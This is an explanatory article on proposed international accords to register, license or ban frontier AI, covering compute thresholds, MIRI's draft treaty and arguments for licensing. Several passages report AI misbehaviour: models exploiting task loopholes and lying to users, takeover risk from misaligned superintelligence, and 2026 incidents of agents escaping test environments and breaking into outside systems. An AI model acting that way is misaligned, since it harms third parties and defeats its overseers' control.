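# International accords to register, regulate and license AI, and the obstacles to reaching them

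## What an international accord on AI would register, regulate or license

An international accord on artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement between states on how each will control AI work within its jurisdiction. It could be no more than a shared list of the largest AI models, or it could ban building some of them. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a few companies build with very large amounts of computing power. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, give examples of capabilities that would make such models a risk to public safety: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, hacking on a catastrophic scale, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, and evading human control. As of early December 2026, no treaty obliges states to register or license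 AI.

### Four degrees of control

Proposals differ in how much an authority could learn about AI development and how much of it the authority could stop. From least to most strict, the options are registration, rules of conduct, licensing and prohibition.

Under registration, a developer must tell an authority that a model, a project or a computing cluster exists, but does not need permission to proceed. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes what a national register of frontier models would contain: how much computation and data went into each model, where the data came from, how many parameters (values adjusted during training) the model has, which tests the developer ran, and what the developer knows about the model's abilities and risks. Only the government would see the filing, and the model would not have to meet any standard. Hadfield, a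 legal scholar who first proposed the scheme in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, argues that governments know little about these models beyond what companies choose to disclose, and need to know more before they can write sensible rules. The three suggested a starting threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because officials lacked knowledge of models beyond that point, without claiming that danger began there too.

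A register's usefulness depends on what is filed in it. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) give a cautionary example from American medicine. Sponsors of clinical trials must record their results in a federal database, but a study of a sample of trials found almost 55 per cent in breach of the reporting requirements, and officials avoided punishing anyone.

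Under rules of conduct, a company can start work without permission but must follow legal rules in doing it. It might have to test a model for dangerous capabilities, guard it against theft and report serious accidents. A supervisory authority could demand information, inspect sites, publish the names of offenders, fine them or bar them from the market. Anderljung and colleagues give examples of all these powers from existing law, much of it financial. Because the penalties come after a breach, they are poorly suited to the largest harms.

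Guha and colleagues define a licence as authorisation to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A developer must apply, and can begin work only after the authority has reviewed and approved the application. The authority can also refuse, attach conditions or withdraw the licence later. Governments already license medicines, power stations, banks and air travel. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the riskiest AI work, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and lighter measures look inadequate. In 2023 they thought licensing might be excessive for the models that existed then.

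A prohibition may be permanent, or it may last until stated conditions are met, such as proof that developers can control the prohibited systems. In either case the authority has no applications to review, and its main task is to find out whether anyone is doing the banned work and to stop them.

The labels in actual statutes follow this scheme only loosely. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it weighs each product's costs and benefits first, so its register works as a licence. Guha and colleagues add that a disclosure duty can act as a ban if compliance is expensive enough. Hadfield's register also has more force than its name suggests. Commercial buyers of AI services would have to check that a model is registered, much as employers check that a recruit may legally work, so the government could quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration.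 Whether and when the authority can refuse permission is therefore a better guide to an unfamiliar scheme than its name.

### Research, training and deployment

Any of these controls can apply to research, training or deployment. Research is the search for better methods, through theory and small experiments. Training, which legal texts often call development, is the large computation that sets a model's parameters by exposing it to data. Deployment is the use of the finished model, whether by the public, paying customers or the developer's own staff.

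Public deployment is the easiest to observe, since an official can open an account and try the product. But Hadfield points out that trying a model reveals less than taking apart a car or a medical device, because nobody yet understands well why these models behave as they do, and companies keep their methods of building them as trade secrets. Use inside the company is much harder to observe. Developers commonly use a model internally before they release it, and may never release it.

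Training leaves physical traces because it needs thousands of specialised chips, along with power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, but might miss smaller ones. Satellite images do not show what the chips are computing, so an inspector needs access to the site, the hardware or the records to tell whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions.

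Research leaves the fewest traces, and existing rules mostly exempt it. The European Commission's (2025) guidance on counting the computation behind a model lets companies omit exploratory projects, even those that lead to more efficient training. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a human-rights treaty, does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The law does regulate research in some other fields. Anderljung and colleagues cite the special certificate that the United States requires for experimental aircraft, and the federal programme that registers and inspects laboratories holding dangerous pathogens. Inspectors in those fields can examine an aeroplane or a vial, whereas a new training algorithm may exist only as a few pages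 of code.

Regulating deployment alone, as drug law largely does, would be simpler, but somebody can steal or leak a model before its developer deploys it. In February 2023 the technology company Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose parameters it gave only to researchers who applied. Within a week users had posted them on several websites. A regulator can order a company to switch off its own service, but it has no practical way to recall copies from strangers' computers. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest that a licence for development might be needed as well as one for release. To get the first, a developer might have to show that it can protect the model from theft, and carry out a risk assessment before training starts.

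### Compute thresholds

No authority wants to register every AI model, so a scheme needs a test for which ones count. The usual test is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. A rule applies to models whose training compute is above a set amount, called a compute threshold. For scale, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed.

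Regulators care about danger, but nobody can measure the danger of a model that does not yet exist. A developer can easily estimate training compute from its plans before the run begins, and the firm that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without learning the developer's secrets. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. The link is loose, however, because some small models are dangerous while some large ones are harmless, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to determine which developers must notify the authority and undergo closer examination, and that it generally should not determine by itself which safeguards a model needs.

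For many language models a short formula gives the figure:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the same calculation to find out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more operations, for a total of six per parameter per token. The European Commission accepts this approximation for some dense models (models in which every parameter processes every token).

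Take a model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens (15 trillion):

C ≈ 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is above the threshold of 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act and below the threshold of 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order, which a later administration rescinded.

An outsider can check such a claim by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's own examples assumes H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, working at half of it. At that rate, 25,000 chips would finish this run in about 84 days, in a data centre well above the minimum size that satellites can find. The count is still inexact, and the Commission tolerates an error of 30 per cent of the reported estimate, so a company could report 9 × 10^25 in good faith for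 a run that really took 1.1 × 10^26. That difference would decide whether a rule with a threshold of 10^26 applies, but it would not matter for a threshold of 10^25, since both figures are far above it.

Suppose that states agree on a threshold of 10^25 and that the accord covers training as well as release. If it requires only registration, the company files its figures and starts training on the day it chose. The authority knows who is behind the run and roughly how large it is, but cannot prevent it. If the accord adds rules of conduct, the company can still start on that day, but it must test the model and protect its parameters, and it faces a fine if an inspector later finds that it did not. Under licensing, the company cannot start the run on its 25,000 chips until the authority has approved its security and its risk assessment, and it may need a further licence, about three months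 later, to release the model. Under a prohibition, the run is illegal. To stay within the threshold with a trillion parameters, the company would have to stop at about 1.7 trillion tokens, a ninth of the data it had planned to use.

With the threshold at 10^26, the same run would escape all four, if the company's estimate is right. An accord can also set more than one threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the thresholds in proposed agreements into "strict" ones, above which training is forbidden, and "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. If the regulated threshold were 10^25 and the strict one 10^26, this company would need a licence, and training on a fifth more data would be forbidden.

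### Treaties, declarations and national law

States can write any of these controls into a treaty or a declaration. A treaty binds its parties in international law. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* requires them to perform it in good faith and bars them from using their national law as an excuse for not doing so. The Department of Justice Canada defines a declaration as generally a non-binding statement of principles with political or moral force. However, the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Definition of key terms used in the UN Treaty Collection* includes declarations among the instruments that can bind states. Whether an instrument is binding depends on whether the parties intended it to be, rather than on its name.

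Governments often prefer agreements that are not legally binding. Mathias Forteau is studying these agreements for the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law. Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, records that their number is growing and that states value their flexibility and informality. A declaration that AI companies ought to register large training runs would be quicker to agree than an equivalent treaty, but a state that ignored it would break no law.

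A treaty ordinarily binds companies only through the state, which must pass or adapt its own law, name an authority and set penalties. Under the Council of Europe's convention, each party must address the risks that private companies create, but it may either apply the treaty's principles to them directly or take "other appropriate measures", so two companies doing identical work in two member countries may face different duties. The convention does not cover matters of national defence. A licensing treaty would require far more of national law. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for sharing frontier models with federal evaluators. A paper from the Hoover Institution notes that the order, by its own terms, cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing. The American government therefore could not rely on that order to carry out a licensing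 treaty.

### Why national rules may not be enough

A state could adopt any of these controls alone, and a large state's controls would also affect developers abroad. Hadfield expects a national register to cover foreign developers too, because they would have to register to sell there. It would not cover a developer with no interest in that market, and it would do little about an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change, once someone abroad has published it. A criminal in one country can use a model from another to help attack computers in a third, and a company that dislikes its government's licensing terms may be able to train its models elsewhere.

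*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), Wade Hoxtell's study for the Berlin think tank GPPi, identifies fragmentation as a problem because companies and regulators face rules that do not match. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has counted more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, and the vast majority are non-binding.

People who accept that the problem crosses borders commonly take one of four positions on the remedy. Some would prohibit the most dangerous work, above all the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Others would let advanced development continue under a licensing regime that states share. A more cautious group would start with narrow agreements on a few urgent matters and extend them if states keep to them. A fourth group would let each state decide for itself,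 because they think a global regime would fail or do more harm than good.

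## The case for prohibiting the most dangerous AI development

Supporters of a prohibition argue that governments could not license superintelligence as they license medicines and power stations, because no authority could test it, and people would not survive a failure and so could not correct the rules afterwards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has set out this position in the most detail. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a complete treaty of fifteen articles. They concede that a ban is not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, but argue that superintelligence is an exception.

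### Why a licence might not be enough

The case for prohibition starts from the difficulty of alignment, which means making an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Training sets a model's billions or trillions of parameters, and nobody can inspect them to predict what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation, or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved much easier versions of the problem. Users still get frontier models to produce output that developers try to block, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. Developers can correct such faults in today's models, but a misaligned superintelligence might permanently disempower humanity, either to stop people building rivals to it or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

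The draft starts from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. The case for a ban requires much less certainty. Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be enough, since regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere take strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. The 10 per cent figure comes from expert opinion, and nobody can check it against past cases. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

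The objection to licensing rests on a separate claim, that nobody can tell beforehand which step will be fatal. Before training a model, developers cannot confidently predict what it will be able to do. An official reading the licence application would know no more than they do, and nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, "including regulators or an international standards body". A licence would therefore permit what the authority exists to prevent. Testing the finished model might come too late, because a model that could automate AI research might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years. The draft therefore sets a ceiling well below the level at which its authors expect danger.

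Supporters of prohibition reject two less drastic plans. One is a short pause in which AI systems do the alignment research. Early systems might be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones might be too dangerous to trust with it. The other is to build defences and adapt, as societies do with most technologies. But some attacks, possibly including those with engineered pathogens, are much easier to carry out than to stop.

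The ban would have to be global. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They argue that a global ban could be enforced because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which states can trace.

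### Three different bans

Campaigners have proposed at least three prohibitions, which would forbid different things.

In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two non-profits, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain uses of AI and certain behaviours by AI systems. Examples of possible bans on uses include letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, mass surveillance, and passing an AI off as human. Examples for behaviours include helping to develop weapons of mass destruction and self-replicating without explicit human authorisation. The campaign does not endorse a particular list, leaving that decision to scientists and diplomats. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. As of early December 2026, governments have not reached such an agreement.

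The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control of the result, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The recorded signature count is 71,390. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports five Nobel laureates among them and describes the group as the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The statement's brevity probably helped it attract such a broad group. It does not specify when ordinary AI work becomes the development of superintelligence, who would decide that scientists agree, or how anyone would measure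 public support.

MIRI's draft followed in November 2025. Scher and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2026 as an example of how the Statement's prohibition could work in practice. It would ban measurable activities that lead towards superintelligence, chiefly large training runs and certain kinds of research.

MIRI's draft would prohibit the company described earlier from training its model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP on 25,000 H100 chips, because the draft's limit is 10^24 FLOP, which those chips would pass in less than 23 hours. Under the Statement, somebody would have to decide whether the model was a step in developing superintelligence. Red lines like those in the examples would allow the company to train the model if the model could not replicate itself without permission, and to release it if it gave no help with weapons of mass destruction. A fraudster who used a small, old model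 to pose as a human being would cross a red line, but neither of the other bans would apply.

### Limits on training

Article I of the draft forbids each party to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. Because nobody knows when further progress would produce it, the article also forbids activities that materially advance towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

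Article IV applies the limits, which depend on training compute.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or permission needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

The ceiling is lower than the amount of compute companies had already used to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year. People could keep using those models, many of which anyone can download, but could not retrain them extensively. The coordinating body could also authorise larger training runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving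 vehicles or medical technology.

A developer in the middle band would have to submit its code, data and compute estimate, and could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing before it started, and the coordinating body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. Article XIII lets that body test the finished model to see whether the thresholds need changing. Sixteen H100 chips would reach the lower threshold in about a week, so these rules would apply to many university laboratories as well as large companies.

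In the middle band, the prohibition works as a licensing regime, stricter than most advocates of licensing propose. The red lines campaign also expects national authorities to license advanced systems. MIRI's draft differs from a licensing treaty in having a ceiling, above which an ordinary application cannot succeed however good the developer's safety case is. Below the ceiling, officials would need much the same skills and powers under either scheme.

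### The chip register

Limits on training would be easy to evade if companies or states could train models on hidden hardware. Article V therefore covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find all such clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and file a register of their location, type, number and connections. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. Owners could keep their chips, and the owner of a small cluster might use it remotely after moving it to a larger site.

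The deadline looks optimistic given the timetable in the paper's own appendix. Authorities would be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to find the rest, down to clusters of 16 H100-equivalents.

Article VI would extend monitoring to chip factories and halt production wherever monitoring was impossible. The governing council could also cap annual output, so that no state could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement. Under Article VII, inspectors would check that the chips were running permitted work, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

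These provisions assume that existing models are safe to keep running. In August 2025, the authors thought it was not obvious that the models of the day could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a treaty negotiated now might also have to control how people use existing models, which the authors expect to be harder and more invasive than controlling training.

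### Limits on research

The most unusual part of the draft is its ban on some research, which the authors call "normally a bad idea". They include it because better algorithms would wear away the limits on compute. On the historical trend they cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. With chips running at half their peak speed in a low-precision format, 16 H100s would need about 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. If the trend continued for t years, the time needed to train an equally capable model on the same chips would be

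T = 730 / 3^t days

After two years, a cluster too small to appear in the register would need about 81 days to train a model that the treaty set out to prevent, and after four years it would need nine. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer architecture behind modern language models alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

Article VIII therefore restricts research on more capable or more efficient general-purpose training, on training across dispersed sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Officials would classify each restricted topic as "controlled", meaning researchers could study it under supervision, or "banned", meaning nobody could study it, fund it, teach it or publish on it. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

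Under Article IX, each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which they think is few enough for many of them to be tracked. They admit that a small team working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

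Supporters of a ban on publishing and teaching parts of computer science cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as their main legal precedent. Under the act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private work. American courts have never settled whether that rule is compatible with the constitutional protection of speech, and the proposed ban would probably face the same challenge.

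### Who would decide

Article III gives authority to an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which manages registers, monitoring and research controls day to day. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

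Other states would have much less say. Under Article XIV they can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees on it. A country that joined could therefore be bound by stricter limits that it had never accepted. The authors argue that this arrangement can adapt quickly and reflects where frontier development takes place, and they expect the council to grow if other powerful states negotiate a place on it.

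The consensus rule also weakens enforcement against the two leading members. Article X allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, but the council must approve each one by consensus. As written, either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's information and letting them use their own intelligence services. It also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. If one party suspects another of cheating, Article XI gives the suspected state 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

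### States that stay out or leave

A state that did not join would be refused AI chips and the machines for making them, unless the technical body made an exception. It could still rent computing power in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else. Access to chips is meant to attract members, and the proposal would add sanctions where it does not.

Article XII goes further. If there were credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, was trying to build superintelligence, a party could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy its data centre by military force. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, keep the action proportionate and stop once the threat had ended, and other parties would promise not to retaliate. Non-members would not be bound by that promise, so attacking a nuclear-armed one could start a war.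 MIRI's *Summary* of the draft presents the article as a way to avoid military conflict, because the treaty also offers inspections, dispute procedures and sanctions that parties can try before using force.

A state could leave, but Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must hand over or disable all its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after leaving, it would remain open to attack under Article XII.

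### Introducing and lifting the ban

MIRI does not expect governments to sign the whole draft at once. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path in six stages, which they do not present as a recommendation. The United States and China would first declare that they will not be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other of major training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, and in the fourth the agreement would take effect. The fifth stage would be for solving alignment and the social problems that superintelligence would bring, and the sixth for building superintelligence safely. A government that favours only narrow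 agreements could support the first two stages without accepting the ban.

The treaty has no expiry date, and its articles set no conditions for ending the ban. The accompanying text suggests waiting for a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, settled agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Unlike the Statement, it does not list public consent. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The authors think the halt could last for decades. In practice, it would last until Washington and Beijing both agreed to relax it.

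### What a ban would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge most of the drawbacks that an opponent would raise. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The United States would give up its lead, which they estimated in 2025 at about six months. Inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, though the draft reduces this risk by keeping data on site and allowing more automated checks at sensitive facilities. They answer that racing towards superintelligence is worse than all of this.

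They also accept that a government could abuse the powers the treaty requires to centralise computing, monitor training and keep track of researchers. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because whoever first controlled an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, would hold unprecedented power. This argument is strong against people who want no regulation but weaker against those who want licensing with public oversight, because licensing could also keep such power out of a few private hands, with fewer restrictions on research.

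The problem they can do least about is political will. They wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. MIRI answered in a later summary that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. There is already some public support. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, polling by the Statement's organisers found that 64 per cent agreed with it and 5 per cent favoured the status quo. The organisers had an interest in the result, and agreeing with one sentence does not commit anyone to supporting chip inspections or a ban on research.

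In September 2026 US lawmakers introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department of AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. More than 70 members of Parliament then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Even if both bills became law, they would bind developers in only two countries, and by MIRI's reasoning they would delay superintelligence only until a developer elsewhere caught up.

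## The case for regulated development over prohibition

Many people who fear advanced AI would still rather license it than ban it. Most of their arguments against prohibition appeared in 2000 and 2001, in replies to a magazine essay by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems.

Joy feared that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines on the scale of molecules) could end the human race. His remedy was "relinquishment", or "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". A decade later, the law professor John McGinnis wrote in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that Joy's main idea for carrying this out was an oath, modelled on the Hippocratic one, by which computer scientists would promise to avoid research that might lead to AI capable of displacing humanity.

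Joy's plan would have given up whole fields of science and relied on conscience for compliance. MIRI's draft treaty is much narrower and relies on inspectors, so an argument that works against Joy's plan may fail against a ban on large training runs.

In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos both rejected relinquishment, but for different reasons. Dertouzos's objection, which has held up poorly, was that people had always been bad at judging where technology was heading and that nobody had grounds to predict whether machine intelligence would ever arrive. Kurzweil took the dangers seriously and argued that a ban would make them worse. Today's supporters of licensing mostly follow Kurzweil.

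### The benefits of AI

The philosopher Max More made the humanitarian objection to Joy in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He wrote that implants were already restoring hearing and sight, and that billions of people would die of diseases that the relinquished technologies might cure. Kurzweil added that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for companies and nations. McGinnis expected that AI could also analyse the effects of other new technologies quickly enough for governments to act on the warnings. More recently, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the UN Security Council that his company had announced the discovery of a molecular machine that might offer a new way to edit genes.

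Supporters of a ban can answer that most of these benefits don't require superintelligence, and that MIRI's draft exempts existing models and medical research. Amodei's example supports their case a little, because the discovery was made without superintelligence. They can also point out that a temporary ban only delays benefits.

A postponed treatment, however, does not help a patient who dies waiting for it, and MIRI thinks its proposed halt could last for decades. This objection to a ban therefore grows stronger the longer the ban lasts, but it does not settle the matter for anyone who puts the risk of extinction at several per cent. More conceded that relinquishment would be the rational choice if it greatly reduced that risk and sacrificed little, but he denied that it would do either. He also held that survival alone was not enough, and that people might rightly prefer the pursuit of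 knowledge to better odds of surviving, a position few governments would want to defend to their voters.

### Developers who ignore a ban

McGinnis argued that a ban would empower "the worst nations on earth". He reasoned that computing power matters to armies, so a government that broke the agreement would gain a military advantage over those that kept it. If the United States gave up AI, hostile states would also have more reason to develop it. Similarly, More thought that partial relinquishment would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to the hateful and authoritarian.

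A simple inequality shows what this argument depends on. Let s be the probability that a ban holds everywhere, d the amount by which it then lowers the chance of catastrophe, and h the amount by which it raises that chance if it fails and leaves reckless developers in front. Setting aside the lost benefits, a ban lowers the overall risk if

s × d > (1 − s) × h

Suppose that a successful ban would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, so that d is 9 percentage points, and that a failed ban would raise it by 3 points. The ban is then worth trying if it has more than a one in four chance of success. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the two sides fail to address each other's arguments. If the chance of success is "practically zero", as More put it, even a very large d would not justify a ban.

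Whether s is really so low depends largely on whether other states could see a violation coming. McGinnis thought they could not. A nuclear bomb needs a large industrial base, he wrote, whereas AI research "can be done in a garage" or at an institution no richer than a college. That was a reasonable description of much AI research in 2010, but training a frontier model today needs a data centre that satellites can find. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note that the supply chain for computing power is concentrated, so suppliers can also refuse to sell to a particular buyer. A state that defied the ban would have trouble getting chips, and its rivals would probably learn of a large training run in time to respond, which would make its head start worth much less than a secret one. Small-scale research of the kind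 McGinnis described could become relevant again, though, if better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a dangerous model needs.

His argument is also a problem for supporters of licensing, who often overlook that he opposed heavy regulation as well as prohibition. A company that trains AI without a licence avoids the costs and delays that its licensed competitors face, and a state that shelters it gains an advantage over states that comply. Anyone who thinks cheating would wreck a ban therefore has to explain why it would not also wreck a licensing treaty.

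Licensing can be safer than a ban, partly because it gives a cheat less of an advantage. Under a ban, the first developer to exceed the ceiling overtakes every law-abiding developer at once. Under licensing, law-abiding developers keep advancing, so a cheat has further to go to get ahead of them, and they can use their own models to build defences. This argument assumes that the licensed models are themselves under control, so it does not show that licensing is safer in every case.

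Prohibitionists deny this. McGinnis hoped that the United States would get ahead by funding "friendly AI", meaning AI that would not decide to harm people. Panels of experts would award the money, as they do for medical research. But he admitted that the government did not know enough to set clear requirements for such a project, or even to define a successful result. An official writing the conditions of a licence would face the same difficulty.

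### Work that goes underground

Kurzweil's main objection to abandoning broad areas of technology was that it would drive them underground, where "the less stable, less responsible practitioners" would end up with all the expertise. Licensing instead gives developers who want permission a reason to come forward, and the authority learns about their methods in the process.

Events in 2026 give this argument some support. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had reached outsiders' systems during tests. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) describes an October call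 by more than 400 scientists for an international body to which developers would report every such containment failure. Under prohibition, a developer whose model escaped would be much less likely to report it, because the model itself would be illegal.

Authorities could still monitor AI development under a ban on large training runs if the ban came with a chip register like the one in MIRI's draft. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, inspectors could use some of the same methods to enforce a ban. Keeping development legal also does not guarantee that developers will be candid, since sponsors of American clinical trials have failed to file their results. Kurzweil did not rely on candour in his alternative to relinquishment, which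 included computer-assisted police surveillance as well as professional ethics and regulators.

The objection is weak against a ban on training with 25,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but stronger against a ban on research, where the authority depends heavily on what researchers choose to tell it.

### Research that is hard to define

McGinnis doubted that scientists could obey a ban on dangerous AI research even if they wanted to. There are many routes to powerful AI, and a researcher cannot know in advance which discovery will matter. A method that reduces the computation needed to train a weather model might do the same for a language model. Kurzweil made a similar point about nanotechnology, which he saw as the result of countless projects with different aims rather than a single programme that a government could shut down.

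Prohibitionists can avoid much of this problem by banning large computations rather than ideas. The essay Keep the Future Human argues that governments should prohibit a runaway to superintelligence but manage powerful general-purpose systems, and it asks for prohibitions with definitions "as crisp as possible". A compute threshold is easy to define precisely, but the right level is unclear. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating models at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

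A licensing authority also needs a threshold and could set it just as badly, but its mistakes would be easier to correct. If a harmless project falls above the licensing threshold, its developer loses some time getting a permit, whereas a developer above the ceiling of a ban has to give up the project or seek an exemption.

So McGinnis's argument fails against limits on training but remains a serious objection to limits on research. Prohibitionists cannot simply drop the research limits, since they themselves predict that better algorithms would make a cap on compute less effective. Supporters of licensing would have the same problem, and if they lowered their threshold as algorithms improved, they would have to license more and more small projects.

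### What states would sign

The last argument is that governments are more likely to accept licensing than prohibition. It seemed obvious to More that the world's six billion people would not all give up technologies that promised wealth, health and military power. McGinnis expected governments to stop their scientists from keeping Joy's oath, because advances in computing were too important to defence. Governments would give up less under a licensing treaty, since their companies could keep building and selling AI, so more of them would probably sign it, and sooner.

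Some AI companies also accept conditions on development in principle. Xinhua reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Amodei asked for common testing standards and ways to verify that states keep their commitments. Both men run companies that depend on continued development, so their support for regulation is weak evidence of how they would respond if a regulator refused them permission to build a system.

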